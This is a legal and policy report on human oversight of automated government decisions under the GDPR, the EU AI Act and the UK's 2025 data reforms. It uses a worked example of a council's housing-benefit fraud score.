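# Human oversight of automated decisions in government: what guidance and data protection law require

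## Automated decisions, human oversight and the kinds of rule that govern them

Automated decision-making in government is the use of computer systems to make decisions about people, or to help officials make them. These decisions include who receives a benefit, who gets a visa, whose tax return an inspector opens and whom the police treat as likely to reoffend. In Britain, a public register of algorithmic tools listed more than 100 systems by November 2025, according to the draft impact assessment for the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). (The ICO, or Information Commissioner's Office, is Britain's data protection authority, the regulator that supervises and enforces data protection law.) Some of these tools look for welfare fraud, some score the risk of claims for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, and others help choose which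 taxpayers to investigate. Governments use such tools partly to save money. The Department for Work and Pensions estimates that its algorithms for detecting Universal Credit fraud could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31.

In a government survey that the ICO quotes, 91% of British adults had concerns about computers making important decisions about them without human involvement. Officials usually respond to such concerns by calling for human oversight, which means any arrangement that lets people monitor, change or stop what an automated system does. Ministries ask for it in ethics guidance, and legislators have separately set conditions on decisions that a machine takes alone.

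### From a score to a decision

The systems produce a few kinds of output. A score is a number, usually an estimate of how likely something is. A flag marks a case that has crossed a threshold, and a ranking puts cases in order of priority. An eligibility result indicates whether a person qualifies, and sometimes for how much. None of these affects anybody until an official or other software acts on it.

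Suppose a council pays housing benefit on 10,000 claims. Its software gives each claim a fraud score from 0 to 100, based on the claimant's declared income, household and payment history. The software flags claims that score above 80, and 400 do. Of these, 120 are fraudulent and 280 are honest, but the council does not know this split.

*Humans in the lead* (Shoosmiths, 2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, describes three stages in a case like this: processing of personal data, then profiling, and finally the decision. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Here the fraud score is profiling, and stopping the money is the decision.

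The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, a chapter of draft guidance from March 2026 on automated decision-making (ADM), interprets "decision" broadly but excludes cases where software merely applies a rule that a person has already set. On that reading, a fixed savings limit that the software only checks may fall outside the special rules, while the fraud score falls inside them because it evaluates the claimant. Another chapter, *What is ADM?*, notes that a system need not involve AI or complex algorithms to count as ADM.

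### Three places to put the official

The council can connect the score to the payment in several ways. Three of them recur throughout the law and the research.

In the simplest one, automatic suspension, the software stops payment on every claim above 80 and sends a letter, and no one at the council looks at the case. This is a solely automated decision, meaning a decision about a person with no meaningful human involvement. In the ICO's view, the people who designed the model do not count as involved, because they finished their work long before anyone's claim came up, and neither does a clerk who only types in the data. The decision is also significant, meaning that it has a legal effect on the person or a similarly serious one. The ICO counts approving or refusing a benefit as significant. The special rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions that are both solely automated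 and significant.

Under the approval set-up, an official opens each flagged claim, sees the score and must press a button before payment stops. That official is a human in the loop, a person who must act on each case before the decision takes effect. The outcome is meant to be an assisted decision, which an official takes after seeing a score, flag or recommendation. The UK government's *Ethics, Transparency and Accountability Framework for Automated Decision-Making* contains the same distinction. Its example of an assisted decision is a manager issuing a warning about lateness after a clocking-in system flags the employee.

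Even with the button, meaningful human involvement requires someone with the authority, competence and information to change the outcome, and routine approval does not count. The ICO expects the reviewer to have discretion, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant data. It expects this in every case, before the decision reaches the person affected. If one official has to clear the council's 400 flags in a seven-hour day, each claim gets 63 seconds. If the official opens only one flag in ten, the other 360 suspensions are solely automated, because the ICO does not accept spot checks as involvement in the cases nobody checked.

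When the ICO studied recruitment, it found that many employers using automated tools were probably making solely automated decisions, and that several were unaware of this or did not acknowledge it, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, recommends in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is acting on its own and build its oversight accordingly.

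The remaining set-up is review on complaint, in which payment stops automatically and an official looks at the file only if the claimant objects. This is review after the decision, meaning that a person reconsiders an automated decision once it has taken effect, usually at the affected person's request. The review does not turn the original suspension into an assisted decision. The ICO gives the example of a bank where software sets credit limits and staff look at a case only when the customer challenges the result. It concludes that the decision lacks meaningful human involvement.

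Review on complaint still matters legally, because people subject to significant, solely automated decisions have a right to human intervention, to give their side and to contest the outcome. A council that chose automatic suspension would have to offer something like it. Shoosmiths treats human review both as a factor in whether a decision is solely automated and as a duty owed to people when it is. In practice, review on complaint helps only those who complain. In the example, if 50 of the 280 honest claimants complain and win, the other 230 remain without their money.

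Human oversight is broader than any of these. When software suspends benefits automatically, a manager who monitors the weekly number of suspensions and can switch the software off is exercising oversight, but each suspension is still solely automated.

This literature uses the word "meaningful" inconsistently. The ICO's test for "meaningful" involvement concerns the reviewer's authority, training, information and timing. The EDPS calls oversight meaningful when it improves the quality of the decisions. An official could pass the ICO's test on every claim and still make the council's decisions worse. This report uses the ICO's legal sense and treats whether oversight improves decisions as a separate question for the evidence.

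### What the oversight is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list roles a person might play in an automated process, including correcting errors, fitting a general rule to a particular situation, protecting dignity and being accountable. Officials and legislators often ask for a human without choosing among these roles, although the choice affects where in the process the human should be placed.

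Catching errors is the most commonly mentioned aim of human oversight. Out-of-date records or a badly chosen threshold can harm many claimants at once, so the check has to come before payment stops, and the reviewer needs evidence beyond the score. The council bought the system to improve on its officials but now relies on them to notice when it is wrong, an awkwardness that Crootof and colleagues point out. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other information shows it to be wrong, makes errors harder for officials to catch. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises against putting a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm. The council's software would fail that test however good the officials were, because seven in ten of its flags are wrong.

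Judging individual circumstances is a different task. A claimant's declared income might vary because a warehouse gives her different shifts each week. The score may be sound for claims like hers in general and still be wrong about her. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones, and that only human judgment can meaningfully provide this. An official who sees the same fields as the software can do little of this without someone asking the claimant for more information. The drawback is that discretion brings back some of the variation between officials that automation removes, and the ICO counts consistency among the benefits of automation.

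Dignity concerns how the council treats the claimant, whatever the result. A conversation with a person who listens and gives reasons may respect the claimant's dignity even if the suspension stands. Approval by an official who never contacts the claimant probably does little for dignity, because to the claimant it looks the same as automatic suspension.

The last aim is to have someone to hold responsible, and that person need not look at individual claims. In its automated decision-making framework, the UK government wants a senior owner for every major process that departments consider automating, and ministerial sign-off for any system that makes significant decisions, because officials act on behalf of a Secretary of State who answers for them. It is riskier to put responsibility on the official who operates the system. Crootof and colleagues warn that people tend to blame the human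 in the loop for design failures, and cite the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, in which staff exposed the reactor core after faulty instruments showed an open valve as closed.

These aims can conflict. The EDPS suggests having more than one person independently check high-stakes decisions, and rotating staff across tasks to keep them alert. Both measures should help catch errors, but they also make it less obvious who made the decision and less likely that a claimant deals with the same official twice.

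### The kinds of rule, ranked by force

The table ranks the rules by what an outsider, such as the claimant, can do with them.

| Kind of rule | Who must follow it | Who can enforce it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Every organisation within its scope | The claimant can complain to the regulator or seek compensation in court; the regulator can fine |
| Statutory code | The same organisations, indirectly | No one can sue over the code alone, but courts and the regulator must take it into account |
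| Regulator's guidance | No one, strictly | The regulator enforces the statute, normally on its own published reading; a court can disagree |
| Administrative directive | Government departments | The central ministry can demand compliance; the public has no direct right to sue |
| Ethics framework | No one, unless a department makes it a condition of its own work | Managers and internal reviewers can ask about it |
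| Voluntary charter | Bodies that choose to sign | Critics can embarrass a signatory that breaks its word |

The highest-ranking rules are statutes. The two that matter most here are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whose Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions, and the UK GDPR, whose version of that restriction Parliament relaxed from February 2026. According to Shoosmiths, a claimant can seek compensation for a breach that caused some form of damage. The ICO can impose fines of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

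A statutory code is a document that Parliament requires a regulator to write. Under section 127 of the Data Protection Act 2018, *Effect of codes issued under section 125(4)*, breaking a code does not by itself make anyone liable, but courts and the Commissioner must take a relevant provision into account if it was in force at the time. Since May 2026 the ICO has had a duty to write such a code on AI and automated decisions. Arnold & Porter expect it to have the same legal effect, and do not expect it to come into force before 2027. The ICO was still gathering evidence for it in the autumn, with a deadline of 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

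Until then British organisations have guidance, which is currently a draft. The ICO describes the draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, as its interpretation of the law together with recommendations, and plans to base the code on it. The consultation closed in May 2026. On 13 November, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". So its detailed test for meaningful human involvement, applied to the council above, could still change.

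An administrative directive is an internal rule that binds government departments but gives the public no direct right to sue. Canada's federal government has one on automated decisions. The British requirement to publish records of algorithmic tools works similarly. Central departments must comply, but the government only recommends it to local authorities, so the invented council could ignore it. Inside a central department, a directive backed by an attentive ministry may well have more effect than a regulator's guidance, even though it ranks lower in the table.

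Ethics frameworks and voluntary charters are soft law, meaning official principles, guidance or charters that no one can directly enforce in court. Regulators' guidance is also soft law, but it is backed by a body with enforcement powers. Soft law can set a stricter standard than statute. The UK government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* says officials should avoid fully automated decisions where the outcome could significantly affect people, and should have a person make the final decision. Current statute allows a British public body to make many such decisions without a person if it provides the required safeguards.

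### What each kind of source can show

A reader can learn from a statute or guidance document what the council ought to do, but not what it does. Courts and regulators decide how the wording applies to real facts, but only in disputes that somebody brings, and a claimant who never learns of the score is unlikely to bring one.

Compliance records, such as registers, audits and impact assessments, show whether the council has documented a human check, but they are often the council's own account. The ICO cites a survey of organisations using AI in which 84% said they check automated outputs and only 2% reported no oversight. These self-reported figures don't show how well the organisations check.

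In an experiment, researchers know which advice is wrong, so they can count how often people follow it and compare their decisions with those of a group who saw no advice. However, they usually cannot reproduce working conditions in a council, such as the backlog, the manager's targets and the official's hundredth case of the week.

Field records come from real officials, but the right answer is often unknown. An override rate of 2%, meaning that the official departs from the system's recommendation in 2% of cases, could reflect an excellent system or an official who accepts nearly every recommendation without checking it. In the example, a perfect reviewer would override 280 of 400 flags, or 70%, but a careless one could also reach 70% while releasing the wrong claims. As a partial remedy, the EDPS suggests inserting simulated anomalies into the work and recording how accurately staff respond.

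Inquiries can draw on internal papers and testimony, so they are the best source on why officials did not intervene. But they usually begin after a scandal, so they are poor evidence of how often the same arrangement works without a scandal.

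## The European legal texts: the GDPR and the AI Act

### From a French law of 1978 to Article 22

Europe's rule on automated decisions began in France. The French data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile of that person. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. The law also let people learn and dispute the reasoning used in automated processing when its results were used against them.

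The EU took up the weaker rule in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. Every member state had to give people a right not to be subject to decisions that had legal or significant effects and rested solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for example their creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. There were exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law authorised. When the European Commission explained an earlier draft in 1992, it worried that a computer's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. This problem, called automation bias, affects officials who still make the decision themselves. Article 15 applied only when no official made the decision, so it missed many of the cases that had worried the Commission.

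The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018, and Article 22 is its version of the rule. As a regulation, the GDPR binds organisations directly. The drafters dropped the condition that the processing must evaluate the person, so Article 22 covers automated processing in general, "including profiling". They also added an exception for consent, a right to human intervention and a limit on the use of sensitive data.

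Dropping the evaluation condition matters for simple systems. The Article 29 Working Party, where the EU's data protection authorities coordinated their views until 2018, considered a speeding fine based purely on camera evidence to be automated decision-making, even if nobody profiles the driver. The ICO's draft guidance might well exclude the same fine, because the software only compares the car's speed with a fixed limit.

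### What counts as a solely automated, significant decision

Article 22 of the GDPR begins by giving people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them (GDPR.eu, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*).

The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. When software and officials work in sequence, it can be hard to say which step is the decision. In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that a credit score can be a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

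The word "solely" is harder to interpret. In its guidelines on automated decisions and profiling, revised in February 2018, the Working Party rejected the literal reading, under which an office could escape Article 22 by having a clerk press a button. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", and a person who routinely applies automatic profiles without any real influence on the result does not count as human involvement. As in the ICO's later test, the overseer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record in its impact assessment how far a person takes part and at what stage.

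If the council with the fraud score were in an EU country, its 400 suspensions could well count as solely automated. Its official has the authority to release a payment, but 63 seconds per claim is probably too little time to consider all the relevant data. However, the guidelines don't set a minimum time or an override rate below which involvement stops being meaningful. They are also soft law, although the European Data Protection Board, the Working Party's successor, endorsed them in 2018.

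Most government decisions about individuals easily meet the condition on effects. The Working Party's examples of legal effects include denial of a benefit such as housing benefit, refusal of entry to a country and denial of citizenship. It considers an effect similarly significant if, for example, the effect greatly changes someone's circumstances or choices, lasts a long time, or leads to exclusion or discrimination.

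Choosing whom to investigate is harder to classify. When software selects a taxpayer for an audit, the taxpayer owes no more tax than before, so a tax office can argue that the selection alone has no significant effect. The argument is weaker if the office freezes a refund while it investigates.

### Why governments rely on legislation

An organisation may take a significant, solely automated decision only when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

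Contract and consent are easier for a bank to rely on than for a benefits office. A housing benefit claimant has no contract with the council, because her entitlement comes from statute. Consent must be freely given, which the GDPR's preamble describes as unlikely where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, in particular where the organisation is a public authority. A claimant who needs the money for rent is hardly free to refuse automated processing. An office that relied on consent would also need a separate manual process for everyone who refused.

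The remaining option is legislation, which a government can usually propose itself. The preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which a law might authorise automated decisions.

The safeguards people get depend on which exception the organisation uses. Article 22(3) requires it to offer at least human intervention, a chance for people to give their point of view and a way to contest the decision. But Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* reproduces the paragraph's wording, which covers only "the cases referred to in points (a) and (c)", meaning contract and consent. When legislation authorises the decision under point (b), that legislation must itself lay down "suitable measures" to protect the person, and Article 22 does not list any.

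Under this wording, a parliament could authorise automatic suspension of benefits and give claimants safeguards other than human intervention, such as a detailed explanation and an appeal to a tribunal. The right to human intervention is therefore least secure under the exception that governments use most, although summaries of Article 22 often present that right as general.

The preamble, however, suggests that the safeguards also apply to decisions under legislation. Recital 71 states that such processing should "in any case" come with safeguards, including human intervention and an explanation of the decision. Recitals guide courts in interpreting a regulation but create no duties of their own. A court that wanted to extend the listed safeguards to decisions under legislation would have to explain why Article 22(3) omits point (b).

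Police and prosecutors fall under a separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless legislation authorises the decisions. Unlike the GDPR, it has no exception for contract or consent. The authorising law must provide at least a right to human intervention, so on paper a suspect has a firmer guarantee of reaching a human than a benefit claimant does. Article 11 also bans profiling that results in discrimination based on special category data.

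Special category data includes information about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Under Article 22(4) of the GDPR, a solely automated decision may not rest on such data unless the person has explicitly consented or the processing is necessary for a substantial public interest on the basis of law. Suitable safeguards must be in place in both cases. A ministry will usually need legislation here also, for example to automate decisions on sickness and disability benefits, because an office cannot assess eligibility without health data.

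### How Germany and France authorise automated decisions

Germany and France have each passed general laws on automated decisions by public authorities, and they drew the line in different places.

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since January 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act (a binding ruling in an individual case) entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgment in the matter. A parking permit that follows directly from an address and a vehicle registration could qualify. Suspending a benefit on suspicion of fraud would generally not qualify, because somebody has to judge how strong the suspicion is and whether to suspend the benefit.

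German authorities that use automatic systems must also consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the automatic procedure would miss. The tax code provides a mechanism for this. Software may assess a tax return unless there is a reason for an official to handle it, and taxpayers can create such a reason by filling in a designated field. They can therefore reach an official before the decision, whereas human intervention under the GDPR normally comes afterwards. The German social security code has a similar rule for benefits, but unlike Section 35a, it does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions.

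France relies more on explanation and appeal. In June 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation against the constitution, examined a bill that allowed authorities to take individual decisions solely by algorithm. It upheld the bill in Decision 2018-765 DC because of the guarantees attached:

- The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm, and must explain the algorithm's main characteristics on request. If secrecy rules prevent that explanation, the authority may not decide by algorithm alone.
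- The algorithm may not use special category data.
- If the person appeals to the authority, it must decide again without relying exclusively on the algorithm.

The Council also held that an authority must control its algorithm well enough to explain to a person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it applied the algorithm to them. An authority therefore may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

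This still permits some machine learning. An authority could train a fraud model on past cases, test it, approve it and then use that fixed version, but it could not let the model keep adjusting itself on live claims without supervision. For many models the duty to explain may be the bigger obstacle, because a complex model can be very hard to explain in detail even when it is fixed.

Neither country requires a human in the loop when its law allows software to make the decision. Section 35a is meant to keep software away from decisions that call for judgment. The French law lets software decide and relies on later review, which depends on people complaining.

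### A prohibition, or a right that people must invoke

Lawyers have disagreed about what Article 22 means when nobody objects, because it uses the words "shall have the right". If the article is a prohibition, an office that automatically suspends benefits without a law authorising it acts unlawfully from the first case. If people have to invoke the right, the office acts unlawfully only when it overrides someone who has done so. In the council example, all 400 suspensions would be unlawful on the first reading, and perhaps only the 50 that claimants contested on the second.

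The argument that Article 22 creates a right people must invoke, rather than a ban, rests mainly on the drafting. The article sits in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, directly after the right to object. The Law Enforcement Directive uses the word "prohibited", which suggests that the legislators would have used similar wording in Article 22 if they had intended a ban. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni defended this reading in a 2021 article in *International Data Privacy Law*.

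The case for reading Article 22 as a prohibition rests more on how the article works. If it protected only people who object, an exception for people who have explicitly consented would have little point. In practice, people also often don't know that software made a decision about them, so they can't object to it.

The Working Party read the article as a general prohibition that applies whether or not the person does anything. Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes a similar view in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, which tells the public that such processing is "permitted only" under one of the exceptions. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a guide by the lawyer Thomas Helbing, also treats the article as a prohibition in principle and links it to human dignity. The Court of Justice adopted this reading in SCHUFA, which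 settles the question for now under the current wording.

### Informing people and assessing the impact

Article 22 is of little use to people who don't know that a decision was automated, so three other articles require organisations to tell people about solely automated, significant decisions and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 13 applies when the organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks.

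For the council, this would mean telling claimants that software scores their claims, that payment stops if the score is above a threshold, and which kinds of information raise the score. The Working Party considers that an organisation does not have to disclose the full algorithm but should give people enough information to understand the reasons for a decision.

Governments can be exempt from these duties. Article 14 does not apply where a law expressly provides for an authority to obtain the data and contains appropriate protections, which covers much of the data-sharing between ministries. Article 23 also allows legislators to make necessary and proportionate restrictions to the information rights and Article 22, for purposes such as taxation and social security.

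Another gap in the duty to explain the logic is that it is certain to apply only to decisions under Article 22. If a council official is meaningfully involved and makes the final decision, the council must still tell claimants in general terms how it uses their data, but it may not have to explain how the score works.

Article 35, which applies more broadly, requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Such processing always includes systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people on which significant decisions are based. The word "solely" does not appear in the article, and the Working Party concluded that the duty also covers assisted decisions.

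The assessment must describe the processing, examine whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing. It has no general duty to publish the assessment, so claimants and journalists may never see it.

### The AI Act: oversight as a property of the system

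The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a product-safety approach. It places duties on the "provider", who develops an AI system, and on the "deployer", who uses it. An authority that builds its own software can be both. Most of the duties concern "high-risk" systems, which the Act lists by purpose.

The list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes several uses in policing, asylum and examining visa applications. A listed system can fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. The council's fraud score is probably high-risk because it profiles claimants and leads to the withdrawal of a benefit, although the entry on benefits does not mention fraud detection.

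Software that selects taxpayers for inspection will often fall outside the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The list has no general entry for tax, and the Act's preamble distinguishes the administrative work of tax authorities from law enforcement.

Article 14 is the main provision on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Depending on the risk, the provider either builds the necessary measures into the system or specifies them for the deployer to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

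- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in a particular case;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

A system can meet all of these conditions for good oversight while its overseers still miss most errors. For example, overseers can be aware of automation bias and still be influenced by it, and experiments are needed to show whether warnings or training help. Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from street cameras, by requiring at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Legislators can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

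Article 26 of the AI Act requires an authority that deploys a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. These requirements closely resemble the Working Party's test but have a different legal role. Under the GDPR, these qualities help to determine whether a decision counts as solely automated, so an office that provides them can take its decisions outside Article 22. The AI Act requires them however the office organises its decisions. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

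The same article requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*, an entry in a database that tracks technology regulation, classes this as a right of the person affected.

Under Article 27, public authorities must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before first using most listed high-risk systems. The assessment covers how they will use the system, whom it may harm and how, what human oversight they will provide, and what they will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They report the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. If a data protection impact assessment already covers some of this, the new assessment only has to complement it.

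Article 86 of the AI Act gives individuals the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers significant decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a listed high-risk system and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

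These duties apply whether or not the decision is solely automated. The table compares how each rule would apply to the council's fraud score, assuming the software is a high-risk AI system.

| Rule | Software suspends payment alone | An official decides after seeing the score |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Applies, so the council needs an exception, in practice a law | Does not apply if the official's involvement is meaningful |
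| GDPR Articles 13 to 15, on explaining the logic | Apply | No firm duty to explain the logic |
| GDPR Article 35, impact assessment | Applies | Applies |
| AI Act Articles 14, 26 and 27, on oversight and fundamental rights | Apply | Apply |
| AI Act Article 86, explanation of the decision | Applies, unless the GDPR already gives the same right | Applies |

Under the provisions in the lower rows, a claimant whose case an official approved in 63 seconds could ask what part the score had played without first proving that the approval was a formality.

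The AI Act does not replace Article 22 of the GDPR, and it does not generally require a human in the loop. A council that suspended payments automatically might well satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act if a manager could switch the system off. Only data protection law would require the council to find legislation that permits the suspensions.

The Act also leaves out software that only executes rules written by people, because it defines AI systems by their ability to infer outputs from the data they receive. It therefore does not cover a conventional benefits calculator, even though a wrong threshold in one could harm thousands of people.

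Enforcement differs too. Anyone can complain to the market surveillance authority about a breach of the AI Act, but the Act contains no right to compensation like the one in the GDPR. Deployers that neglect their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Under both laws, each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

### The omnibus proposals in December 2026

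On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to both laws in a package of "omnibus" regulations, which amend several laws at once. Only the part on the AI Act has passed.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced Parliament's approval of the amendments to the Act on 16 June 2026. They entered into force on 27 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The main change for public authorities is a delay. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amended Act, puts it at 16 months for the listed uses, such as benefits and policing (from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027), and 12 months for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028).

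As of December 2026, no authority has to comply with Articles 14, 26 or 27 yet. Many systems already in use may have even longer. The Act as adopted in 2024 generally exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began, unless their design changed significantly, and gave those intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. Article 86 is in a later chapter than the postponed duties but covers only high-risk systems, so it isn't obvious that a claimant could rely on it before December 2027.

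The Commission proposed replacing the right that opens Article 22 of the GDPR with a rule that a significant decision may be solely automated "only where" one of the three exceptions applies. It also wanted to let organisations rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision.

Critics saw this as reversing the article. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal shifts the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, described the current law as a general ban that the Commission wants to move away from.

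The criticism is more convincing about the tone of the Commission's wording than about its legal effect. If a decision may be automated "only where" a condition holds, automating it in any other case is unlawful, whether or not anyone invokes a right. On that point the Commission's wording is arguably clearer than the present text. But it would remove the statement of an individual right, and that statement gives courts a reason to interpret the exceptions narrowly. The contract change would loosen the rules, but it would help banks and insurers far more than governments.

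Member states resisted the new wording. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped the change to the article's structure. A later draft of 21 May, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), keeps the current "right not to be subject" to such decisions. The exception for decisions authorised by legislation is unchanged, and the listed safeguards still apply only to decisions based on contract or consent. Under this draft, a ministry that relies on an authorising law would see little change.

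Other parts of the May draft would affect public authorities more directly. The Commission had proposed exempting organisations from informing people under Article 13 in some simple, low-risk situations. The draft would not allow this exemption in dealings with public authorities, as Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* also reported. The draft would also replace the national lists of processing that requires an impact assessment with a single European list, and introduce a common assessment template.

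The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October. Talks between the institutions can begin only once Parliament also has a position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Two parliamentary committees had published a joint draft in June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reported that it largely preserved the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. But on 7 December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament had paused its negotiations after a split within its largest group, the European People's Party. Until the institutions agree, Article 22 applies in its 2016 wording.

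## The British legal text since February 2026

Britain kept the GDPR as the UK GDPR when it left the EU, and for several years its Article 22 was almost the same as the EU's. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D. A British council may now let software suspend a benefit without relying on a law that authorises automation, provided that the software uses no special category data and the council gives claimants certain safeguards.

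### The old rule and section 14

The old British text, which Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces, allowed significant, solely automated decisions under the same three exceptions as the EU version: contract, explicit consent and authorisation by law. Like the EU version, it listed no safeguards for decisions authorised by law and left domestic law to provide them.

Parliament set out the safeguards in section 14 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*. An authority had to tell the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that it had taken the decision solely by automated means. The person then had one month to ask the authority to reconsider the decision or take a new one that was not solely automated. The authority had to comply, consider any relevant information the person sent, and tell them in writing the steps it had taken and the outcome.

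Some departments already had legislation allowing automated decisions. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make many benefit decisions that the Secretary of State would otherwise make, as long as an officer is responsible for operating it. Section 2 does not cover councils' housing benefit decisions, so the 2025 Act probably changed less for the Department for Work and Pensions than for councils.

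### What Articles 22A to 22D changed

Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Previously, the word "meaningful" had appeared only in guidance. The Act doesn't define it, but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. This counts against the council whose official approves fraud scores, because the score is profiling and the official has little else to go on.

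Article 22B still bars software from taking a significant decision alone if the decision rests even partly on special category data. There are two exceptions. The first applies if the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind the decision. The second applies if the decision serves a substantial public interest and is either necessary for a contract or has a basis in law. Because partial reliance is enough, the restriction would probably cover the whole score if the council's software used a claimant's disability benefits as one input among dozens.

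The article also rules out solely automated decisions by organisations that rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a new list of pre-approved purposes for using data. This matters little to public authorities, which normally rely on their official tasks instead.

For all other significant decisions, an organisation no longer needs an exception. It must instead provide the safeguards in Article 22C, which now cover every significant, solely automated decision, including those under legislation. It must:

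- give the person information about the decision;
- let them make representations about it;
- let them obtain human intervention;
- let them contest it.

The new list is vaguer than section 14 about notice, because it does not specify when notice must be given or require it to be in writing. It is more generous about claimants' deadlines, since Article 22C sets none. Under section 14, a claimant who waited six weeks after receiving the notice lost the right to reconsideration.

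According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the ICO has described the overall change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". She adds that the new rules are not retroactive, so the old Article 22 still governs a suspension from January 2026.

Article 22D lets ministers adjust these rules through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Ministers can mostly only strengthen the safeguards. They can add measures, specify how and when organisations must provide them, or declare certain measures inadequate, but they may not amend Article 22C itself. Their power over the definitions goes further, because they can provide that a given type of case does or does not involve meaningful human involvement. If they provided that opening each flagged claim counted as meaningful involvement, the council's 400 claimants would lose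 all four safeguards, even though the official still spent only 63 seconds on each claim.

### Police and intelligence services

Sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018* set separate rules for when police, prosecutors and other authorities process data for law enforcement. A council that suspends a benefit follows the UK GDPR, but if it then prosecutes the claimant for fraud, it probably has to follow these sections for the prosecution.

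They use the same definition of a solely automated decision and the same four safeguards, but cover only decisions with adverse effects. The restriction on sensitive data is looser because a law requiring or authorising the decision is enough, without a separate test of substantial public interest.

An authority can also withhold the safeguards when necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation or to protect public security. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Unlike a benefit claimant, the suspect gets a human review without asking for one. But the suspect may never learn of the decision, so the reviewer may have to reconsider it without the suspect's account.

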